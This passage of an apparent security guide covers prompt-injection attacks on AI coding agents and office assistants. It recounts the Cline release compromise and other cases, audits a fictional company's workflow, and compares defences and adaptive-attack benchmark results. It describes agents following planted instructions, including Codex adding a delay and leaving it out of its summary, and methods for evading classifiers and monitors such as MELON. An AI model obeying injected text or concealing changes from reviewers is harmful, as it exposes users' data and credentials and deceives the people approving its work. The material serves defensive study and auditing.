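Someone else had already attacked. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover an issue opened on 28 January. Its title was an instruction for Claude to install a package, worded much like Khan's tests. The issue came from an account called glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i". About five minutes later, the attacker closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public copy of Cline's repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found them there.

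On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page that the team checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but an added script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

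| Step | What Khan demonstrated | Evidence from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude install a package | It worked in every attempt on his copy of the repository | The archived issue of 28 January |
| The package runs the attacker's code | Also shown on the copy | A package script that would download more code, which its author later deleted |
| The attacker replaces cached packages | Not on Cline, though Khan had used the method elsewhere | Failures in the nightly workflow from 31 January to 3 February that match traces of Khan's own tool |
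| The nightly workflow gives up its tokens | Not demonstrated | No public record of the theft, but someone later used the npm token |
| The attacker publishes a release | Not demonstrated | Version 2.3.0 on npm |

The evidence is strongest for the first and last steps of the attack. The middle steps are inferred, but the inference is strong because the known route explains both the failures and the later use of the token. The attacker's identity is unknown, though Bargury suspects a bug hunter, partly because the installed program was harmless.

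Rizwan calls the effect on users low, which is fair for this release, but the token's holder could have published malware just as easily.

Cline has since removed the issue workflow and stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with short-lived credentials. It also now tests that old credentials have stopped working, a step that both Cline and LiteLLM had missed.

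### Other attacks on coding agents

**A coding agent can run a harmful command that isn't in the repository.** Mozilla's 0DIN team asked Claude Code to set up a project whose instructions looked ordinary, in a demonstration that eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates to 25 June. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, a package in the project was designed to fail and display an error message recommending another command. That command fetched text from an internet address record the attacker controlled and ran it, giving the attacker remote access to the computer.

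A reviewer could read every file in the repository without seeing the harmful command, and the attacker could change the record after the review. 0DIN wants agents to show developers what a command will actually run, and it advises developers to treat setup instructions from unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

**A security review by a coding agent can trigger an attack.** Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute hid instructions in an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to check it for weaknesses. Both agents ran a malicious program from the library, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. They were in modes that skip user approval for commands that an automatic check classifies as safe. That check also judges text that the attacker helped to write, so an auditor can't treat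 it as a reliable barrier.

The researchers informed both companies, although neither company's disclosure policy covered the report. They conclude that agents like these are unsafe for defensive work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees. He blames the common but avoidable practice of giving one process untrusted files, a shell and sensitive data. His objection is persuasive for a review in an empty sandbox, where the malicious program would find nothing to steal.

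**A malicious dependency can add instructions that a coding agent follows.** In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers gave Codex a project that used a malicious library. When the project ran, the library created an AGENTS.md file that told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave it out of its summary. A developer had asked for a new greeting, but Codex followed the file and added the delay.

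OpenAI concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, according to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page. This is mostly right, because the library was already running code and could have edited the program itself. But the attack also adds a way to mislead the person who approves the change. Reviewers should read the changed lines rather than rely on the agent's summary, and the agent's instruction file should be read-only while the agent works.

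**The software around the model can be at fault.** At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. Mynavi News (2026) reports that the flaws were in the programs that manage the agents' tools and permissions. The Gemini CLI flaw had the maximum severity score, 10, and could have let an attacker compromise the tool's own repository. The Codex flaw let an attacker change AGENTS.md because of a mistake in how the software marked files as read-only.

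The vendors fixed all five flaws before Novee published them. An auditor needs to record the agent's version and retest its restrictions after each update, because the software may not enforce a setting even when it is correct.

### Five checks, in order

The checks below are in the order an attack would reach them. If the auditor finds a firm barrier at an early check, an attacker can do less damage, but the auditor should still complete the remaining checks.

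1. **Who can trigger the workflow?** Read the triggering event and any list of permitted users, where an asterisk means everyone. Then open a harmless issue from an account with no special rights and see whether the agent starts. If a maintainer has to approve each run, the agent should receive the exact text the maintainer saw, because the author may edit the issue afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 AI actions had a setting for who may start them, so the workflow's author usually has to add the rule.

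2. **Which token does it hold?** List the permissions of the workflow's token and every other credential on the machine, including the key for the model. On GitHub, the event `pull_request` withholds the repository's secrets from pull requests made by outsiders, while `pull_request_target` can make them available. An agent that reads strangers' code should normally use the first.

3. **Are reading and publishing separate jobs?** They should run on different machines under different accounts. Check everything that passes from one to the other, including the model's answers. A token for test releases needs the same protection as one for ordinary releases, unless the auditor has confirmed that it can't publish those.

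4. **Do the jobs share a cache?** Search the release workflow for steps that restore saved files, and look in its logs for files that came from a cache. On GitHub, a workflow can write to the cache even if its own file never mentions one. The release job should install its packages from the lockfile each time.

5. **What can the sandbox reach?** Start a shell where the agent runs and try to read credentials, contact other servers and change files that a later job uses. Record each failed attempt as evidence.

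### Larkfield's workflow before and after

Larkfield's agent uses the same account as the release process, so an attacker who takes control of the agent through an issue could reach private code and the credentials for publishing Larkfield's software.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new issue | Any new issue, with a daily limit on runs to control costs |
| Token | The build server's account, with access to all repositories and to publishing credentials | None in the agent's job |
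| Reading and publishing | One server | Separate machines and accounts |
| Cache | Shared with releases | None for the agent or for releases |
| Sandbox | None, with access to any website | A temporary virtual machine that can contact only the model |

The new workflow has five steps:

1. Ordinary code creates a virtual machine and copies in the issue, the approved plugin and the public code from the main branch. The packages are already installed, so the agent doesn't need a package registry.
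2. The agent investigates the fault and writes a patch and a short report. Its requests to the model go through a proxy outside the machine, which adds the key. The workflow then deletes the machine.
3. A second job, with no language model, checks which files the patch changes. It rejects any patch that alters a workflow, an instruction file or the lockfile. Otherwise it opens a draft pull request, using a token that works only on the public repository.
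4. Tests run on another temporary machine without secrets. The patch may contain code that a stranger influenced, and running the tests executes it.
5. An employee reads the changed lines and decides whether to accept them. The release job later builds the software from the approved code on its own server.

The agent no longer needs the outside MCP server, because ordinary code now fetches the issue and opens the pull request. Larkfield can disconnect the server and revoke its credential, which also removes a component that the auditor couldn't inspect. But employees now have to handle faults that depend on private code, and the agent can't install a new package by itself.

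| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's job can't reach publishing credentials | Failed attempts from a shell inside the virtual machine | Supported |
| The agent's job can't change the packages used in a release | No shared cache, and a release log that shows a fresh installation | Supported |
| Every patch that an employee accepts is safe | The employee's review and the test results | Not established |
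| Nobody exploited the old workflow | Incomplete logs | Not established |

For the last claim, the auditor should search old issues for instructions aimed at an agent, including issues closed or renamed within minutes. The issue that started the attack on Cline was later deleted, so finding no such issues on GitHub wouldn't prove that there were none. Larkfield should replace every credential that the old workflow could reach and confirm that the old ones no longer work.

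## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Larkfield could protect its coding agent by running it on a temporary machine with nothing worth stealing. An office assistant is harder to isolate because it has to handle private files and strangers' emails in the same session. Suppose Larkfield wants an assistant that can read an employee's email, open company files and send messages. Some of the emails may contain injected instructions, so the auditor has to find out what would stop the assistant from carrying them out.

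Some defences act on the model or on the text it reads, and they work only if a model judges that text correctly. Others use ordinary software to check the tool calls the model requests. An operator can use both, but an auditor needs different evidence for each. The auditor can only test a model's judgement on a sample of inputs, but can read a software rule and confirm that the program applies it to every call.

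### Defences that depend on a model's judgement

**Marking outside text** takes fewer resources than the other options. Spotlighting puts markers around the text or encodes it to help the model tell it apart from instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks written in advance succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 15% with sandwiching and 18% with spotlighting. With Llama 3.3 70B, sandwiching lowered the rate from 15% to 7%.

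**Input classifiers** examine outside text before the agent reads it, and block or remove anything that looks like an injection. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model as the classifier, and outperformed most of the specially trained classifiers it was compared with. However, it missed an injection worded as a company audit procedure, which required someone to collect all Slack messages and send them to an outside website after a new colleague joined. The injection did not tell the model to ignore earlier instructions.

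Classifiers can also interfere with ordinary work. With one called PIGuard, the share of tasks the Gemini agent completed when there was no attack fell from 58% to 35%.

Developers can **train the model** to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to ignore commands in the data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers that obey it.

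These methods usually train on a fixed collection of obvious attacks, so they may not help against a new wording. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks. Each rewrite kept the attacker's goal but presented it as part of a normal procedure, with several reasonable steps before the harmful one. The success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, which checks an agent's steps.

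Their own training method, CoDeL, keeps changing the attacks as the model learns. Each round has two stages:

1. An attacking model searches for injections that still work, varying when the text appears, how it is disguised and its exact wording. The search favours attacks that take several steps to show any effect.
2. The agent's model trains on those attacks and on ordinary tasks. A step earns 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. The same step earns 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the turn.

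The separate score for progress keeps the model from refusing everything. Removing it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 83% to 49%.

On Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36% to 4%, and the share of tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack rose from 63% to 78%. Training on a fixed set of attacks left the attack success rate at 10%. The researchers tried CoDeL only on two small models, and a company that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way. Even a 4% attack success rate is a problem for an email assistant, since an attacker can send many emails.

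### Defences that ordinary software enforces

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, while outside text goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `#summary`. The privileged model doesn't receive the answers, but it can use their names in commands, such as one to send `#summary` to a colleague.

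**CaMeL**, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, turns the plan into a program, which the privileged model writes from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before each tool call. An email can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it.

Private information can still leak indirectly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used an error that an attacker could trigger.

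*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes **FIDES**, a Microsoft system that labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, can change its plan as results arrive. The software shows the planner a name in place of each untrusted result. The planner can read the result itself if it needs to, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software restricts its tool calls accordingly.

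**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice, for example. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. A separate program then checks whether a change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and those that add permissions need approval. In the researchers' AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

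An operator can set Progent to approve every new permission automatically, so an auditor needs to check that setting. The auditor also needs to review the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that the rules are easy to get wrong.

### Sending a report to an address in an email

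Suppose that a Larkfield employee asks the assistant to send the quarterly report to the address given in an email from the company's outside accountant. A system like FIDES would label the values as follows:

| Value | Trusted or untrusted | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Public, the default in FIDES |
| The text of the email | Untrusted, because an outsider wrote it | Private to the sender and the employee |
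| The address taken from the email | Untrusted | Private to the same people |
| The quarterly report | Trusted, because Larkfield's finance team wrote it | Private to Larkfield's staff |

Let trust(x) be T if a value x is trusted and U if it is untrusted. Let readers(x) be the set of people allowed to read x, which includes everyone if x is public. When the assistant makes a new value z from x and y, the software gives z the stricter label in each respect:

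trust(z) = T only if trust(x) = T and trust(y) = T

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. A covering note based on the report and the email would therefore be untrusted, and only people allowed to read both could receive it.

Now let send(a, d) be a call that sends document d to address a, and let c be everything the planner had read when it chose the call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a call that sends data out if it meets either of these conditions:

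Trusted action: trust(c) = T and trust(a) = T

Permitted flow: a ∈ readers(d), meaning that the recipient may read the document

The operator decides what happens to a call that meets neither. Larkfield's assistant will ask the employee to confirm if trust(c) = T, and block the call if trust(c) = U. The task then runs like this:

1. The planner reads the request and decides to fetch the email. It has read only trusted text, so trust(c) = T.
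2. The software stores the email as `#email` and shows the planner only that name.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address, which the software stores as `#address` with the label U.
4. The software opens the report and stores it as `#report`.
5. The planner requests send(`#address`, `#report`), and the software applies the rule.

The table shows the result for this call and for several variations.

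| Call | trust(c) | trust(a) | Recipient may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email, extract the address or open the report | T | – | – | Pass, because nothing leaves or changes |
| Send the private report to the accountant's address from the email | T | U | No | Confirm |
| Send the private report to a colleague's address from the email | T | U | Yes | Pass |
| Send a published report to any address from the email | T | U | Yes | Pass |
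| Send the private report to an outside address that the employee typed | T | T | No | Pass |
| Send the payroll file to an outside address, after the planner has opened the email | U | U | No | Block |

The last row shows a typical injection. The planner opened the email, which contained an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger. The software blocks the call even if the model treats that instruction as legitimate.

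The rule is more lenient when the recipient already has permission to read the document. A hostile email could make the assistant send the report to the wrong colleague, but couldn't get it out of the company this way. Larkfield could require both conditions instead of either one, but then employees couldn't send a private report to an outside accountant even if they typed the address themselves.

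The employee's confirmation is the only protection in the second row. The software can't tell whether the address belongs to the accountant. A fraudster could also send a convincing email with a different address and no injected instruction. The employee should compare the address with one that Larkfield already has on file.

All of these results depend on correct labels. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the chat, the software will treat it as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that unlabelled data also counts as trusted in the deployed form of FIDES. An auditor should therefore send an unlabelled value through the system and check whether it is treated as trusted. FIDES and CaMeL also depend on tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, so MCP servers still need vetting.

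### Testing whether outside text caused a call

AttriGuard, the system built by He and colleagues, checks a tool call by making the agent choose its next step again with the outside text toned down:

1. The agent reads everything as usual and proposes a call.
2. A helper model rewrites the outside text to sound less like a command. "You should send the payroll file" might become "The text states that the payroll file should be sent".
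3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same record of earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. The call goes ahead if the agent chooses it again with the same details. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. Otherwise, the software blocks it.

In the email example, the agent would probably still send the report after the rewriting, because the employee asked for that. It would have no reason to send the payroll file, so AttriGuard would block that call. But AttriGuard would let the report go to a fraudster's address without asking for confirmation. He and colleagues exclude such cases from what AttriGuard is meant to stop, because the user has told the agent to take the address from the email.

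AttriGuard fits neither group neatly. Like FIDES, it can refuse a tool call before the call runs. But its decision depends on how well one model rewrites the text, what the agent does on the second attempt and sometimes a third model's assessment of the difference between the two attempts. An auditor can confirm that the software blocks every call that fails the test, but can only estimate how often the test is right.

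The attacks that beat AttriGuard in the researchers' tests all mentioned that more information was available on a certain website, which the agent then visited as a reasonable part of its research. A web request like this can carry private data out.

### The cost in completed tasks, delay and tokens

He and colleagues measured most of these designs with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo. The share of completed tasks comes from runs without attacks, and the other figures are averages per task from runs with attacks. The token counts leave out any helper models.

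| Design | Tasks completed | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 14 | 22,770 | 467 |
| Spotlighting | 66% | 15 | 23,926 | 469 |
| PIGuard | 37% | 12 | 23,598 | 385 |
| PromptArmor | 57% | 18 | 19,013 | 371 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AttriGuard | 54% | 41 | 45,419 | 965 |
| CaMeL | 37% | 105 | 89,720 | 3,242 |

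Meta-SecAlign scores high mainly because its extra training corrected small formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, that the original model often made in its tool calls. These corrections have little to do with security. Training can also make a model less useful. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, StruQ reduced the share of banking and Slack tasks completed from 35% to 18%.

CaMeL's drawbacks look much smaller in its developers' own tests, which Narisetty and colleagues summarise. With OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used a little under three times as many tokens. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from the models, since a stronger one should write better plans. FIDES showed a similar pattern, completing 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the stronger o1.

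FIDES also reduced completed tasks in the other settings. GPT-4o completed 70% to 99% of tasks without a defence, depending on the setting, and 41% to 59% with FIDES enforcing its rules. Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison is unfair to FIDES because the undefended agent never asks for approval, whereas many real agents ask before every action with consequences.

They therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking for approval. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action finished 24%, FIDES finished 50%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59%. PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES but gives the planner the rules and labels, so the planner can choose steps that won't need approval. With o4-mini, when approvals were allowed, PRUDENTIA completed nearly as many tasks as FIDES and needed about half as many approvals.

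Estimates of how much Progent hinders agents vary a lot. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before. Narisetty and colleagues reran it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also had to write the rules, and found that the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. Progent made no difference to the banking tasks but more than halved the share of Slack tasks completed. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues used only eight tasks from each setting, and their company sells agent security tools, so Larkfield should measure task completion and model calls with its own model and tasks.

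### When outside text has to decide what happens

Many useful requests require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. An employee might say "If this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" or "Pay the attached bill". A plan written in advance can't cover every possible email, and an agent loses permission to do much once it opens the email.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see untrusted data before it could choose its actions. This was necessary in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. An operator can estimate the effect of these defences by classifying its own tasks in the same way.

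FIDES can handle some of these requests by limiting what the planner learns from the outside text. For the meeting, the quarantined model would answer only yes or no when asked whether the email requests one, so its answer can't contain a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, and the planner passes the form to the calendar tool without reading it.

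The sender can still influence the answer and fill in the details, so an attacker could book a false meeting. The operator also has to relax the rule for this tool, because even a one-word answer comes from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how well the method works in practice.

If a user tells the agent to complete every task on a list that strangers can edit, an attacker only has to add a task. The attacker's task looks like a genuine one, and the user has asked the agent to do both. Progent would prompt a person for approval if the task needed a new permission, but that person would still have to recognise that the task was false. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks an agent can do safely.

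An operator can limit the actions an agent can take. An agent that pays bills could be allowed to pay only existing suppliers, at the bank details already on file, up to a fixed amount. An instruction injected through a bill could then trigger only payments that Larkfield has approved in advance. An attacker might still get a false bill paid to a real supplier, but Larkfield would have a good chance of recovering the money.

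Larkfield's coding agent is an extreme case because a stranger's issue influences everything it writes. Labels would add little, since the whole patch would be untrusted, so Larkfield relies on isolation and an employee's review.

### False content in a summary

These designs control what an agent does and where data goes, but they can't make outside text true. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the day's emails to be sent to a manager. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, and the planner sends it without reading it. Even if the emails contain false claims, the call passes because the employee chose the recipient and the manager is allowed to see the information.

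One of the emails may contain an instruction to leave out a complaint or write an empty summary. The quarantined model has no tools, but it can still follow that instruction in the text it produces. It may also repeat a false figure from an email that contains no injection. Larkfield could require the text of every message to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send any summary of outside emails.

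CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this kind of attack, and AttriGuard's tests do not cover it. The harm can be serious if someone acts on the summary, for example by paying an invoice that it falsely describes as approved. The assistant should therefore mark the summary as based on outside text and link each statement to the email it came from. Anyone about to make a payment should check the original record.

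### Controls around the agent

A rule restricting the assistant's email tool won't stop data from leaking if the assistant can send it another way. An auditor should list and test every route out, including shells, web requests and images in the assistant's replies.

**Least privilege** limits the data an injected instruction can reach. Larkfield's assistant could have access only to the folders it needs among the current user's files. The auditor can test this by trying to open the payroll file from the assistant's account. If the account can't open it, no injected instruction can make the assistant send it, even if someone has mislabelled the file.

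**Separate credentials** prevent the model from bypassing the rules. The software that checks each call should hold the credential for sending email, and the part that runs the model should have no access to it. Reading and sending email should also use different credentials where the email service allows it. Otherwise, an attacker who gets code running beside the model could send messages without any check.

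**Restricting outbound traffic** blocks routes that the tool rules miss. The assistant's server may need to reach only the email service, the file store and the company that supplies the model, so a firewall should block everything else. Data could still leave through the email service, so the rule on recipients is still necessary.

### Confirmation and approval fatigue

Larkfield's assistant should ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo or affects someone outside the company, unless a rule has already established that it is safe. Ordinary software should decide when to ask and should write the message, because if the model wrote it, an injected instruction could make a dangerous call look routine. For the quarterly report, the message should include the full address, the file name and a note that the address came from an outside email.

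PRUDENTIA can also prompt the employee to endorse a piece of untrusted text, so that it is treated as trusted from then on. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks, and the employee can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. But endorsement gives every instruction in the email the employee's authority, including any the employee overlooked. It is reasonable for a short message that someone has read in full, but risky for a long document or a web page with hidden text.

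People who see too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on this from 2011 and 2016, before agents like these existed. Their own test on simulated websites shows how quickly requests can build up. An agent that needed approval for each click and each piece of typing asked for it between one and four times per task on average, though users wanted only to post a comment or upvote a post. PRUDENTIA completed the same kind of task without asking, because it never had to read the untrusted posts.

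However, they didn't test how real people respond to the requests. They assumed that a person would approve every harmless call and stop every harmful one, and the absence of successful attacks in their AgentDojo results depends partly on that assumption. The evidence supports reducing the number of requests, but it doesn't show how many an employee can handle before becoming careless.

To collect its own evidence, Larkfield should have the assistant log how many requests each employee receives, how many they approve and how long they take to decide. An approval after one second suggests that the employee didn't compare the address. With management's agreement, the auditor can also insert a few test requests that name an obviously wrong recipient and send nothing if approved. If employees approve most of them, the auditor shouldn't count confirmation as a working barrier, and Larkfield should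 block those calls or limit the assistant to recipients it already knows.

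## Testing a system against prompt injection and reading the results

The rules, permissions and confirmation requests around Larkfield's office assistant matter most when its model follows an injected instruction. To estimate how often that happens, an auditor attacks a copy of the assistant that has fake mailboxes and files.

### Setting up the test

1. **State the attacker's goal and access.** For Larkfield, the attacker wants the payroll file sent to an outside address, can email any employee, and knows which model and defences the assistant uses. The plan should also fix how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker learns after each one.
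2. **Choose user tasks.** Take them from what employees ask for in practice, including vague requests such as "deal with this email".
3. **Place the injections where a stranger could put them.** That means the body of an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation. An attack typed into the chat window would be a different test, because the software trusts what an employee types. The log should confirm that the injected text reached the model.
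4. **Define success by what happened.** Here, the attack succeeds if the fake payroll file arrives in an outside test mailbox. If the model requested the email and the software blocked it, the auditor records that separately.
5. **Measure useful work with and without the attack.** An assistant that refuses every request would be perfectly secure and no use to anyone.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of many figures in the previous section, automates these steps. It has four simulated settings, each with its own data, such as an inbox and a calendar, and tools for reading and changing that data. The data has marked places for injections, such as the text of an email or a web page. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

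| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day, and the injection is an instruction to email a security code to the attacker. After the run, ordinary code checks the data to see whether the email was sent and whether the user got the right answer. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

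AgentDojo reports three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the agent is incompetent. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out a useful check in AgentDojo, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do it, its failure to carry out the injection isn't evidence that it is secure. Larkfield's auditor should first switch off the protective rules and, as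 an employee, ask the assistant to send the fake payroll file to the test address.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

AgentDojo's standard attack is a message written as if it came from the user, telling the agent to do another task first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time when it referred to "the user", but only 23.2% when it used the wrong name. An auditor who copies a benchmark attack without adapting it to the company may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the system is.

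Developers can tune a defence until a published attack fails, so a fair test needs adaptive attacks, which the tester adjusts to that defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such attacks on twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers from a model.

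The researchers' automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the scores to write the next version. In some attacks a language model suggested the changes, and in others they trained a model to write better attacks. The table gives the results for nine of the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
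|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer safe answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify outside text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies outside text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

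With fixed attacks, the researchers had measured rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the outside material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this could add a note telling the agent to ignore the injected instruction if it was only writing a summary. The harmful call then appeared in the first run but not in the second.

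The researchers also held a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the contestants succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. The contestants' figure counts a defence as broken if at least one person beat it, so it doesn't measure the chance that a single attempt will work. Most attempts may well have failed.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Their results show that a determined attacker can beat the defences they tested, but not how much effort it would take. None of those twelve defences used ordinary software to restrict tool calls, as FIDES and Progent do.

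### What a cheaper attacker can do

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent uses and sees only how often an injection succeeds. This is realistic for some crimes, such as redirecting payments, where the attacker can't see the failures but can count the payments that arrive.

In AutoDojo, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes possible reasons they worked or failed, and writes a new one. By default, it gets six rounds for each attacker goal. The researchers used 389 of AgentDojo's pairs of user and attacker tasks. They left out office work because their agents often completed neither task in those pairs. These results are for an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

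| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which plans tool calls in advance | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, so a company that relied on the standard test would have seen a perfect score. But AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve, so even a short adaptive test can reveal much of a defense's weakness.

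The rate also depends on the model that PIGuard protects. AutoDojo reached 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Published results for this one classifier range from 0% to the 71% from Nasr and colleagues, and a supplier could truthfully quote any of them.

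Newer models still need adaptive tests. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and rewritten attacks on four models from Chinese developers. On 510 AgentDojo cases without added defences, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 32.9% of cases with fixed attacks and 47.8% with rewritten ones. On a second benchmark of 248 cases, GLM-5.1 resisted every fixed attack, but rewritten attacks succeeded in 33% of cases.

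### Requests that leave the decision to outside text

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside text. The table gives success rates for GPT-4o-mini. The 31% is calculated from their other figures.

| What the request leaves open | Example | Fixed attack, no defence | AutoDojo against PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 17.3% |
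| The details | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | About 31% |
| The action itself | Do all the tasks on the list at this web address | 87.5% | 54.2% |

When the user's request leaves the agent more to decide, an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction. In one run, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack was a message addressed to the assistant, and PIGuard removed it. AutoDojo instead rewrote the bill to include a small fee, the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard found nothing to remove, and the agent paid the attacker. Limiting payments to the bank details already on file, as suggested earlier for Larkfield, would have stopped this however convincing the bill was.

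The figures in the last row come from only four user tasks, which make 24 pairs, so 54.2% is 13 successes. A second benchmark, with 12 such tasks, showed the same pattern in coding and shopping but not in everyday errands, where the undefended agent was about equally exposed whatever the user asked for. The explanation is plausible, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

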